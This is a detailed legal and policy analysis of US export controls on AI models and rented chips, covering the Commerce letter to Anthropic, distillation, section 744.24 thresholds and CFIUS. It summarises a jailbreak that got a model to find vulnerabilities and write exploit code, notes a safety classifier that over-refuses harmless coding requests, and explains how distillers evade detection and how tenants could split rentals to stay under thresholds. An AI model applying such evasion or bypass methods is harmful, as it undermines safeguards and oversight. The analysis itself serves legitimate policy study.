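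The EAR do not apply to published material, which includes software that its maker has distributed widely. A lab that posts its weights for anyone to download therefore needs no licence, even if a Chinese company downloads them the same day. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a model's spread after publication. The exclusion also protects free access to information, a First Amendment value.

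The exclusion for published material has an odd result for powerful models. BIS could stop a lab from sending weights to one foreign customer under a strict contract, while another lab could publish equally capable weights for the whole world. The exclusion makes sense for a textbook, which adds little to what a reader could find elsewhere, but it is harder to defend for costly weights that nobody else had before the lab published them.

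### The weights control that BIS never enforced

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before it left office. The rule added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091, which covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token would cross that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The entry excluded open-weight models, regardless of training compute.

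BIS extended the control to some weights produced abroad. It also told American data-centre operators to treat it as a red flag when the US subsidiary of a foreign company asks them to train an advanced model and hand over the weights. The handover looks domestic, but the parent company may soon have a copy.

The control would have burdened ordinary business. A lab that wants to serve European customers from a data centre in Europe must first copy the weights there, which would have required a licence or one of the rule's exceptions. In return, officials would have seen transfers before they happened. No American rule on weights now requires labs to tell officials before a transfer.

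According to GAO, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which the Trump administration said would have stifled American innovation. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule until it was rescinded.

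The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a rescission rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS removed entry 4E091 and the extension to foreign-made weights in an interim final rule of 19 November 2026 that mainly concerns chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It is taking comments on that rule until 19 January 2027.

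For those 18 months, the regulations contained a licence requirement that officials had promised not to apply, and labs could rely on that promise only as long as BIS kept it. The removal also ends any argument that entry 4E091 made a lab's weights a critical technology for CFIUS.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

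Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

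Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night, Americans included.

BIS often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), this one was unprecedented in its breadth. Lutnick cited two legal provisions:

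- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The latter belongs to section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which sets out a process for controlling emerging technologies. An export control expert cited by Reuters said the department had never used "that power", presumably meaning the clause on interim controls.

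### What alarmed officials, and what Anthropic found

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. They had made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies its computing power.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

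Anthropic called the finding narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to end the restriction, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift it.

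The two accounts rest on different standards, which Hoefer (2026) distinguishes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask what a model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Under a capability standard, a dangerous ability justifies a control even if other models share it. Anthropic's tests matter a great deal under the first standard but very little under the second. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the capability standard too easily, because a government cannot take back a capability after it has spread.

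By including a foreign availability test in section 1758, Congress leaned toward judging a technology by the risk it adds to what is already available abroad. Officials are therefore supposed to weigh evidence such as a Chinese model that finds the same flaws. But that evidence covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If Mythos 5 was as far ahead of other models as Anthropic claimed, officials could reasonably worry about a broader jailbreak that nobody had yet found.

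Critics also suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist earlier in the year. Kessler told a House committee in July that BIS acted on its "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. He also said that is-informed letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

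### Relief on conditions

Lutnick relaxed the requirement on 26 June. His new letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff, the organisations on an attached list, and those organisations' foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The letter did not change the requirement for Fable 5. Read literally, it let foreign engineers at Anthropic work on Mythos 5 again, but they still needed a licence to work on Fable 5, the better-protected version of the same model.

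Lutnick ended the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions from the letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

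By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, computing power for official tests, and staff to work alongside the testers.

These terms resemble a CFIUS mitigation agreement, but no law sets out who negotiates them, how long they last or how a company can challenge them. They also apply to future models, which no export rule covers. The government thus obtained from one company much of what a licensing system for AI models would provide, though it had no such system.

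Other labs have reason to pay attention. On the day of the partial relief, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government asked it to, apparently without a letter. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement in which labs offer new models to officials up to 30 days before release. When asked what would make the next lab come forward, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not.

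### Does answering a prompt release the model?

A foreign user of a hosted model receives the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review argues that neither the statute nor the regulations make this access an export, and BIS's past statements support that view.

In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules if the user received no technology or source code. All three were still on the BIS website in June.

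In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, but it has not become law. BIS had pushed for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That suggests the bureau doubted that its existing powers covered remote access, although agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have.

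Commerce's best reply is probably that access can transfer the technology gradually through distillation, in which a user collects enough of a model's answers to train a similar one. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

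The analogy is persuasive for an ordinary user but weaker for someone who has collected millions of answers, because that person's access is no longer only potential. Even then, the collector has learned the model's behaviour but not its weights, so Commerce would have to persuade a court that a model's behaviour is itself technology.

Rozenshtein suggests the government could argue that the controlled item is the model's answer rather than the model. If an answer contains information necessary to build hacking tools that the EAR already control, the answer may itself be technology, and the lab plainly releases it to the user. This argument would suit a narrow order against particular kinds of output, but it fits the June letter badly because Lutnick named models rather than outputs and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help to make.

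Commerce would also have had to defend the letter's breadth. The military-intelligence provision concerns a short list of countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreign person, including Canadians asking everyday questions. The government could answer that a lab unable to verify nationality cannot distinguish these users from an intelligence officer using a false address. That is a serious practical point, but its strength depends on how good the lab's checks are. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 1758 requires.

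The letter had a stronger legal basis for covering Anthropic's foreign employees who handle weights, since giving them the weights probably is a release. Rozenshtein warns that covering these employees may have been counterproductive. In the short term it could shut out researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials, and a lasting control would make it hard for labs to hire foreign talent.

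### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to strike down the order as beyond the government's powers under export law.

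Legion also made a free-speech claim, based on a statute rather than directly on the First Amendment. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials". Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. But Lutnick had relied on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act, which contains no such limit.

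The published-material exclusion is the nearest equivalent in export law, and it creates a dilemma for the government. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If that access released the model, Commerce was restricting something the company had already disseminated very widely, but if access did not release it, there was no release to license. Commerce could respond that each user received only a few answers, so access might reveal something to every user without publishing the whole model to any of them.

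No court has ruled on these questions. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, and its lawyer Diana Shutzer said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat of disruption. BIS could send another lab the same letter, and that lab would have the same arguments and the same commercial reasons to negotiate instead of suing.

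### Distillation

To distil a hosted model, a developer writes or generates a large set of questions in the areas it cares about, such as mathematics or programming, sends them to the model, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, called the student, to produce similar answers. The student usually needs to be reasonably capable already, and its developer needs chips for the extra training. The student may reproduce much of the hosted model's skill in the areas the questions covered, but little of it elsewhere.

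A distiller does not need shares in the lab, a licence to the model or a copy of its weights. CFIUS therefore has no investment to review, and the distiller files no ownership report. Part 850, the US rule on outbound investment, does not apply because no American invests. If BIS's older guidance is right, the lab has not exported anything either. The distiller has probably broken the lab's terms of service, but the lab can only close the account or sue, possibly in a foreign court.

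The queries are also hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Suppose a company opens 1,000 accounts under different names and sends 200 queries a day from each, about as many as a busy programmer's tools might send. After 30 days the company has six million answers, with no unusual activity on any single account.

Anthropic has often warned that Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, extract its models' abilities in this way, and it built a partial defence into Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a review of the release, classifiers flag prompts that look like distillation, and the system either refuses them or passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps business customers' data for 30 days to study misuse. Distillers can still get good answers if they evade the classifiers, and even flagged prompts may be answered by Opus 4.8, which is still a capable model.

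Distillation may have been part of the government's concern in June. Hoefer cites a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared it would distil the model. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. If the report is accurate, the worldwide shutdown was a very blunt response, since it cut off every customer to stop one group. The commitment to report malicious activity suits the problem better, because reports of similar campaigns from several labs could show officials a pattern that no lab could see alone. However, the commitment binds only Anthropic, and the published accounts do not specify whether distillation counts as malicious activity.

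### The affiliate's copy and the customer's account

In the example deal, the lab exports its weights by sending them to a data centre in the fund's home country. No entry on the control list covers the weights, so the lab needs a licence only if the destination is under embargo or the lab knows of a forbidden use or user, such as Chinese military intelligence. Otherwise it can send the weights without telling BIS. If BIS had enforced the Diffusion Rule, the lab would have needed a licence for a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

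| What the foreign party gets | No letter from BIS | A letter worded like Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of closed weights, sent abroad | No licence, unless the user, use or destination is barred | Licence needed |
| Work on the weights as a foreign employee in the United States | Same | Licence needed |
| Answers from a hosted model | No licence, on BIS's older guidance | Licence needed on the letter's terms, but no court has tested them |
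| Weights that anyone can download | No licence | Probably none, because published material is outside the EAR |

BIS could write to the lab before closing, as it wrote to Anthropic, and require a licence for the transfer. But it would have to know about the deal, and the lab has no duty to report it. A letter that arrived the day after closing could stop updates and technical support, but it would not retrieve the weights. The letter would bind the lab, but officials would have to notify the affiliate separately to hold it to the same terms. Until then, the affiliate could let its Chinese tenant use the model, or give it a copy, subject to the same general rules on barred users and uses.

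If the affiliate instead gives up its copy and queries the model on the lab's servers in the United States, it needs no licence, and the lab can close its account at any time. This arrangement is much safer for national security, but it is the one the government acted on in June. China's draft catalogue takes the opposite approach. It requires a licence to send weights to a foreign customer but does not control foreign queries.

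The affiliate would bear most of the risk of a new letter. Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 overnight and waited until 1 July, while the partial relief of 26 June went to a set of American organisations. A lab that verified users' nationality in advance could keep serving Americans. That would be a large task, because an American company's account may include foreign employees, as Legion's did, and the lab would need to check each person who uses it. A foreign customer that cannot tolerate an interruption has good reason to ask for its own copy of the weights, or to download a Chinese model, which the US government could not switch off.

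## Computing power rented across borders

In the example deal, the Chinese company rents chips in the affiliate's data centre. Until November 2026 no American rule clearly prohibited this, although the company would have needed a licence to buy the same chips.

### How rental stayed outside the chip rules

BIS has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restriction to chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or any of the 22 members of Country Group D:5, which include China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the restriction by having its Singapore subsidiary buy the chips.

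Renting computing power was different because the data centre keeps the chips. BIS had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", as WilmerHale quotes it.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. But according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, Malaysia's second finance minister says Western companies dominate among the large cloud operators there and mostly use the capacity themselves.

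According to Mondaq, BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips or services to a data centre that trains models for companies from China or another embargoed country was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. A red flag obliges an exporter to investigate, but it isn't a ban. The warning concerned training, so it did little about Chinese companies renting chips to run finished models.

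### The customer checks proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud providers instead of chip sellers. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities, record details such as their addresses and sources of payment, and certify their procedures to the department every year. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

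The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports. The 2021 order remains in effect, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the proposed requirements are not binding.

The proposal would have covered the rental of chips in American data centres, a route that remains open. The November 2026 rule applies to exports, and National Law Review points out that a chip installed in an American data centre has not been exported. Under the rule, a Chinese company could rent ten thousand chips in Virginia without a licence. American officials can investigate an operator in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but the Virginia operator has no general duty to tell them about the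 customer.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

The interim final rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (RIN 0694-AK50) has applied since 19 November 2026, though BIS may change it after the comment period. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as evidence that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

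The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Exporters now need a licence to send covered chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. The section covers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them (including foreign-made servers), and related software and technology. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

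The threshold applies to computing power at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The sites can be linked digitally, without sharing a building or a dedicated cable.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts indirect access by a company in a listed country, where a data centre customer from elsewhere trains models for that company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. If a Singapore start-up rents 800 Nvidia H100 chips to train a model under contract for a company in Hangzhou, the computing power counts as if the Hangzhou company had rented it. The third case is broad and, read literally, could include a French developer that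 trains a model on rented chips in Norway and sells it to a Chinese bank.

The rule exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese shopping app could therefore rent thousands of chips to choose which products to show its customers. It would lose the exemption if it also used those chips to train a chatbot, because the definition requires exclusive use and excludes systems that generate content. An operator that cannot see what its tenants run will find it hard to verify that they meet these conditions.

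### Duties of sellers and operators

A seller of chips to a foreign data centre must now obtain information about the checks the centre makes on its customers, including whether listed-country persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

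A seller that ships without a licence must tell the buyer that later changing to a restricted use will need BIS's permission, according to National Law Review (2026). The operator is responsible for such a change even if it had no part in importing the chips, and this includes American operators abroad.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to listed-country companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. An application that BIS has not decided by then may not be enough. The rule does not define "significant" here, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

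Future restrictions are a serious threat to operators that buy new chips every year or two, but would have much less effect on those that already have all the chips they need.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents them. Recipients that are American or have an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on buyers, products and quantities. The government may also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

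### Why 12 million TPP is about 750 chips

A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. The formula doubles the rate because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion of these a second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

With 8-bit numbers the H100 is twice as fast, but the bit length is half as long, so the result is the same.

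A data centre can provide up to 757 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, without exceeding the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. It takes fewer newer chips to exceed it, according to National Law Review's estimates.

| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

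The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The new threshold is less than half of that, but it limits how much computing power a tenant uses at once, not its total use over time. A tenant that got 40% of peak performance from 757 H100s could do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. By the estimate given earlier for DeepSeek's V3, it could match that model's training run in about four months and then start another run.

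### The Chinese tenant at 700 and at 800 chips

If the affiliate's Chinese tenant rents 700 H100s, or 11,082,400 TPP, the tenant does not trigger section 744.24 on its own. But the threshold applies to all listed-country customers together, so the affiliate could rent only 57 more H100s to such customers at the same site without triggering it.

At 800 chips the total is 12,665,600 TPP, and the section applies. A seller that knows of the plan needs a licence to ship the chips. If the chips are already installed and the tenant expands its use from 700 chips to 800, the affiliate needs BIS's permission even though no chips are shipped.

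| What the tenant rents | TPP counted | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 chips at one site | 11,082,400 | No, unless other listed-country customers take more than 57 |
| 800 chips at one site | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 400 each for two subsidiaries at one site | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 400 at each of two unlinked sites | 6,332,800 per site | No |

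Splitting the rental between subsidiaries does not help the tenant, because each has the same ultimate parent in China. But if the tenant's engineers form a Singapore company with Chinese owners and no Chinese parent, that spin-off may not meet the headquarters test. BIS wants the customer checks to cover ownership and control so that companies cannot use spin-offs to avoid the rule. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. A company like Manus would need legal advice before renting 800 chips.

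Under the text of section 744.24, the tenant could stay below the threshold by splitting the rental between unlinked sites, for example by renting 700 chips at each of ten. This would help least with training a single large model, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and a network that let them do so would probably link the sites. It would work well for running a finished model or for many small experiments.

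Unrelated operators may also not know about each other. Each would see only 700 chips and have nothing to report to BIS, even if the tenant's own software linked the sites. BIS can close this gap with an is-informed letter, but only after it learns of the arrangement.

BIS says the 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" also covers shipments to a data centre if a listed-country company uses more than half of the centre's computing power. If the affiliate has only 1,000 H100s and a tenant uses 700 of them, then on BIS's reading the chips needed a licence regardless of the 12 million threshold. If the affiliate has 1,400 or more, the same tenant uses no more than half. Nvidia had reportedly told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). That cap would fit the 50% test,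 but 49% of a 10,000-chip centre is 4,900 chips, more than six times the new threshold.

If BIS refuses a licence, the affiliate can end the rental, and the tenant immediately loses access to the chips. This makes rented computing power easier to take back than weights, but the tenant keeps any model it has already trained.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS argues that its power over chips extends to what their owners do with them after export. Its regulations count a change of end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. If an operator starts renting chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats that as a transfer, so the operator needs permission.

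BIS makes a more contentious claim about the past in the preamble to the new rule, where it says the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments that end up with the listed-country company itself. On this view, a chip shipped to a Malaysian data centre for a Chinese tenant that uses most of the centre always counted as "for" the tenant. BIS says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

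Critics can point to BIS's own record. The bureau had advised that computing services were outside its rules, and in May 2025 it described training AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign, which suggests it did not consider such training already illegal. It also pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, but the bill will lapse unless Congress enacts it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

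On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 control applies worldwide to companies headquartered in listed countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Whether renting chips to such a company counts as exporting them for it is a separate question.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data centres "significant but contestable". They are most convincing when a Chinese company ordered the chips through an intermediary or reserved a whole data centre before it was built, and least convincing when an operator bought chips for general use and a Chinese customer later used 51% of them. The 2023 text contains no percentage, and an operator reading the older guidance would have had little reason to calculate one.

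BIS has a stronger legal basis for the new section 744.24 than for the 90-day requirement. It has long required licences for exports that the seller knows are for a forbidden use, and the section adds one more use to the list. But for the 90-day requirement, WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licences for those data centres would lift. An operator that applies for one may also seem to accept that it already needed permission.

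A court may not settle the matter soon. The 2018 export law exempts BIS rules from most ordinary judicial review, so a challenger would probably have to argue, as Legion LegalTech did, that the bureau had exceeded its legal powers. An operator that depends on American chips also has a reason not to sue the agency that licenses them.

BIS's policy on exports to China itself complicates the case for the rule. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has since January 2026 reviewed applications to export some advanced chips directly to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. One condition, printed in the Federal Register (2026), is that the buyer must screen remote users. American officials can inspect chips in Malaysia more easily than chips in China, so a flat refusal to let Chinese companies rent chips abroad would be difficult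 to justify. Reviewing both exports and rentals case by case at least avoids that inconsistency.

### Assurances from the Gulf

Governments can also negotiate terms for particular data centres instead of applying one general rule to all of them. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with the same chairman as MGX, for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the companies signed an assurance agreement developed with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft says it can impose financial penalties on G42 for breaches and enforce them through arbitration in London.

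Later that year BIS created a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance. Operators had to be ready to give detailed information about their customers and security, and the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The November 2026 rule abolished the scheme.

The Trump administration has instead made agreements with individual Gulf states. A framework announced in May 2025 provides for American companies to operate data centres on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to align their national security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent diversion of American technology. In November 2025 Saudi Arabia signed an AI memorandum that promised it access to American systems while protecting those systems from foreign influence. That month the Commerce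 Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

| Arrangement | Who holds the chips | Promises on access | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Microsoft, for services on its cloud | Compliance with security and trade rules; full terms unpublished | Microsoft can seek penalties in arbitration |
| US–Emirati framework, 2025 | American operators, for the services they run | Emirati rules against diversion | No public audit terms |
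| Chip approvals for G42 and HUMAIN, 2025 | The Gulf companies | Security requirements; details unpublished | Reporting to the Commerce Department |

Under the first two arrangements, American companies still run many of the machines and can refuse a tenant or cut off its access. The third gives the Gulf company control of the chips and leaves the United States more dependent on reports. If each GB300 counts as one B300 chip, an allocation of 35,000 amounts to about 1.9 billion TPP. A Chinese tenant would need only 223 of the chips, or 0.6%, to cross the threshold in section 744.24. Checking that all 35,000 chips were still in the building would not reveal that tenant.

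In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into a more favoured group of countries. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests. The change widened licence exceptions for recipients that BIS approves by name, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, although some reports said it made advanced chips licence-free. Other Emirati companies have to petition BIS to be added, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. The November rule kept this system by requiring a licence for chips sent to the Emirates unless every entity involved is approved.

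Because BIS approves companies by name, it can remove one from the list, which gives it strong leverage over a company that wants more chips. It is less clear who would tell BIS about a breach. The Emirati government has promised to police the companies, but its own national security adviser chairs one of them. That tie may make the government's orders effective, but it also gives the government a commercial reason to overlook a profitable customer. A published right for American inspectors to see customer records would reduce the problem, but neither government has published one.

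In the example deal, the fund's home country has no such agreement or exemption. If BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to that country, as it does for most Middle Eastern countries, the affiliate would have needed a licence before it had any chips to rent. BIS could have made that licence conditional on the affiliate refusing Chinese tenants.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia does not yet require data centres to disclose their chips or customers. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. According to The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*, the investment bank MIDF concluded that the rule did not affect operators unless they planned to move the chips abroad. An operator renting chips to a Chinese company over the internet needed no Malaysian permit.

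On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, proposed a law that would require companies planning data centres to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip used for AI) they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). They would also disclose their electricity use. The duty would cover only GPUs subject to American export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to bring a data centre bill to parliament in 2027.

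Electricity use can show that a site is running far fewer chips than it imported, which might mean that someone has moved them. It cannot give an exact count, because cooling and other equipment also use power. Nor can it show who rents the chips, which is the information Section 744.24 depends on.

Johari said in November that he had no details from operators about their Chinese customers, but that the ministry would collect customer information under the new disclosure rules. In The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), the analyst Royce Tan says confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Those that supply only space and power for other companies' servers may not know who the end users are. Tan recommends a confidential channel for reporting to the authorities.

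Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects, 55 of them operating. On 18 November Johari said operators should comply with the American rule and that his government would ask Washington to clarify how it applies to services for third parties, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Operators serving Chinese companies above the threshold must have their American licences by February, months before any Malaysian disclosure law is likely to take effect.

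## Finding undeclared deals and reversing completed ones

The president can order a foreign owner to sell an American company years after a deal closes, but the case reaches the president only if CFIUS learns of the deal. Since 2020, a dedicated Treasury team has looked for deals that nobody filed with CFIUS.

### How CFIUS looks for unfiled deals

The CFIUS team that looks for undeclared deals reads deal databases, bankruptcy filings, company disclosures, press releases, social media posts and blogs about mergers, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *A Look Behind the CFIUS Non-Notified Process Curtain* (2021). It also takes tips from the public, including some that may come from competitors or disgruntled insiders. CFIUS also uses referrals from other agencies, notices from Congress, classified reporting and companies' reports about their own deals.

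In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of possible unfiled deals. It investigated 90 to decide which deserved an official inquiry, opened inquiries into 62, and formally requested filings for nine. In two more cases the parties filed after officials contacted them, without a formal request. If parties refuse to file, any member agency can start a review itself.

About one inquiry in seven ended in a request to file. Mondaq reports 13 requests for 2023 and 12 for 2024. The decline could mean that there were fewer worrying deals, that the team became more selective, or that it missed more of the worrying ones. The figures do not show which explanation is right, and CFIUS does not publish how many of the deals involved AI.

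Inquiries also tend to come late. The law firm Cooley complains in a memo, summarised on Jenkins's deal-law blog, that they often begin years after closing and weigh heavily on small start-ups. In the example deal, the affiliate might have been running the model for a year or more before the lab received its first question.

### Why a licence is harder to find than a share sale

A share sale creates records in several places. The company enters the buyer in its share register, the buyer lists the stake in its accounts, and lawyers on both sides keep the closing documents. A lab usually announces a funding round because the news attracts customers and recruits, and deal databases then record it.

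Even very small purchases can leave public traces. In April 2024 HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, paid $2.92 million for a chip business owned by Emcore, an American aerospace and defence supplier. HieFo did not file, but the Treasury's team found the deal, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026). Emcore was publicly traded at the time and HieFo had issued a press release, so the team could have learned of the sale from either company.

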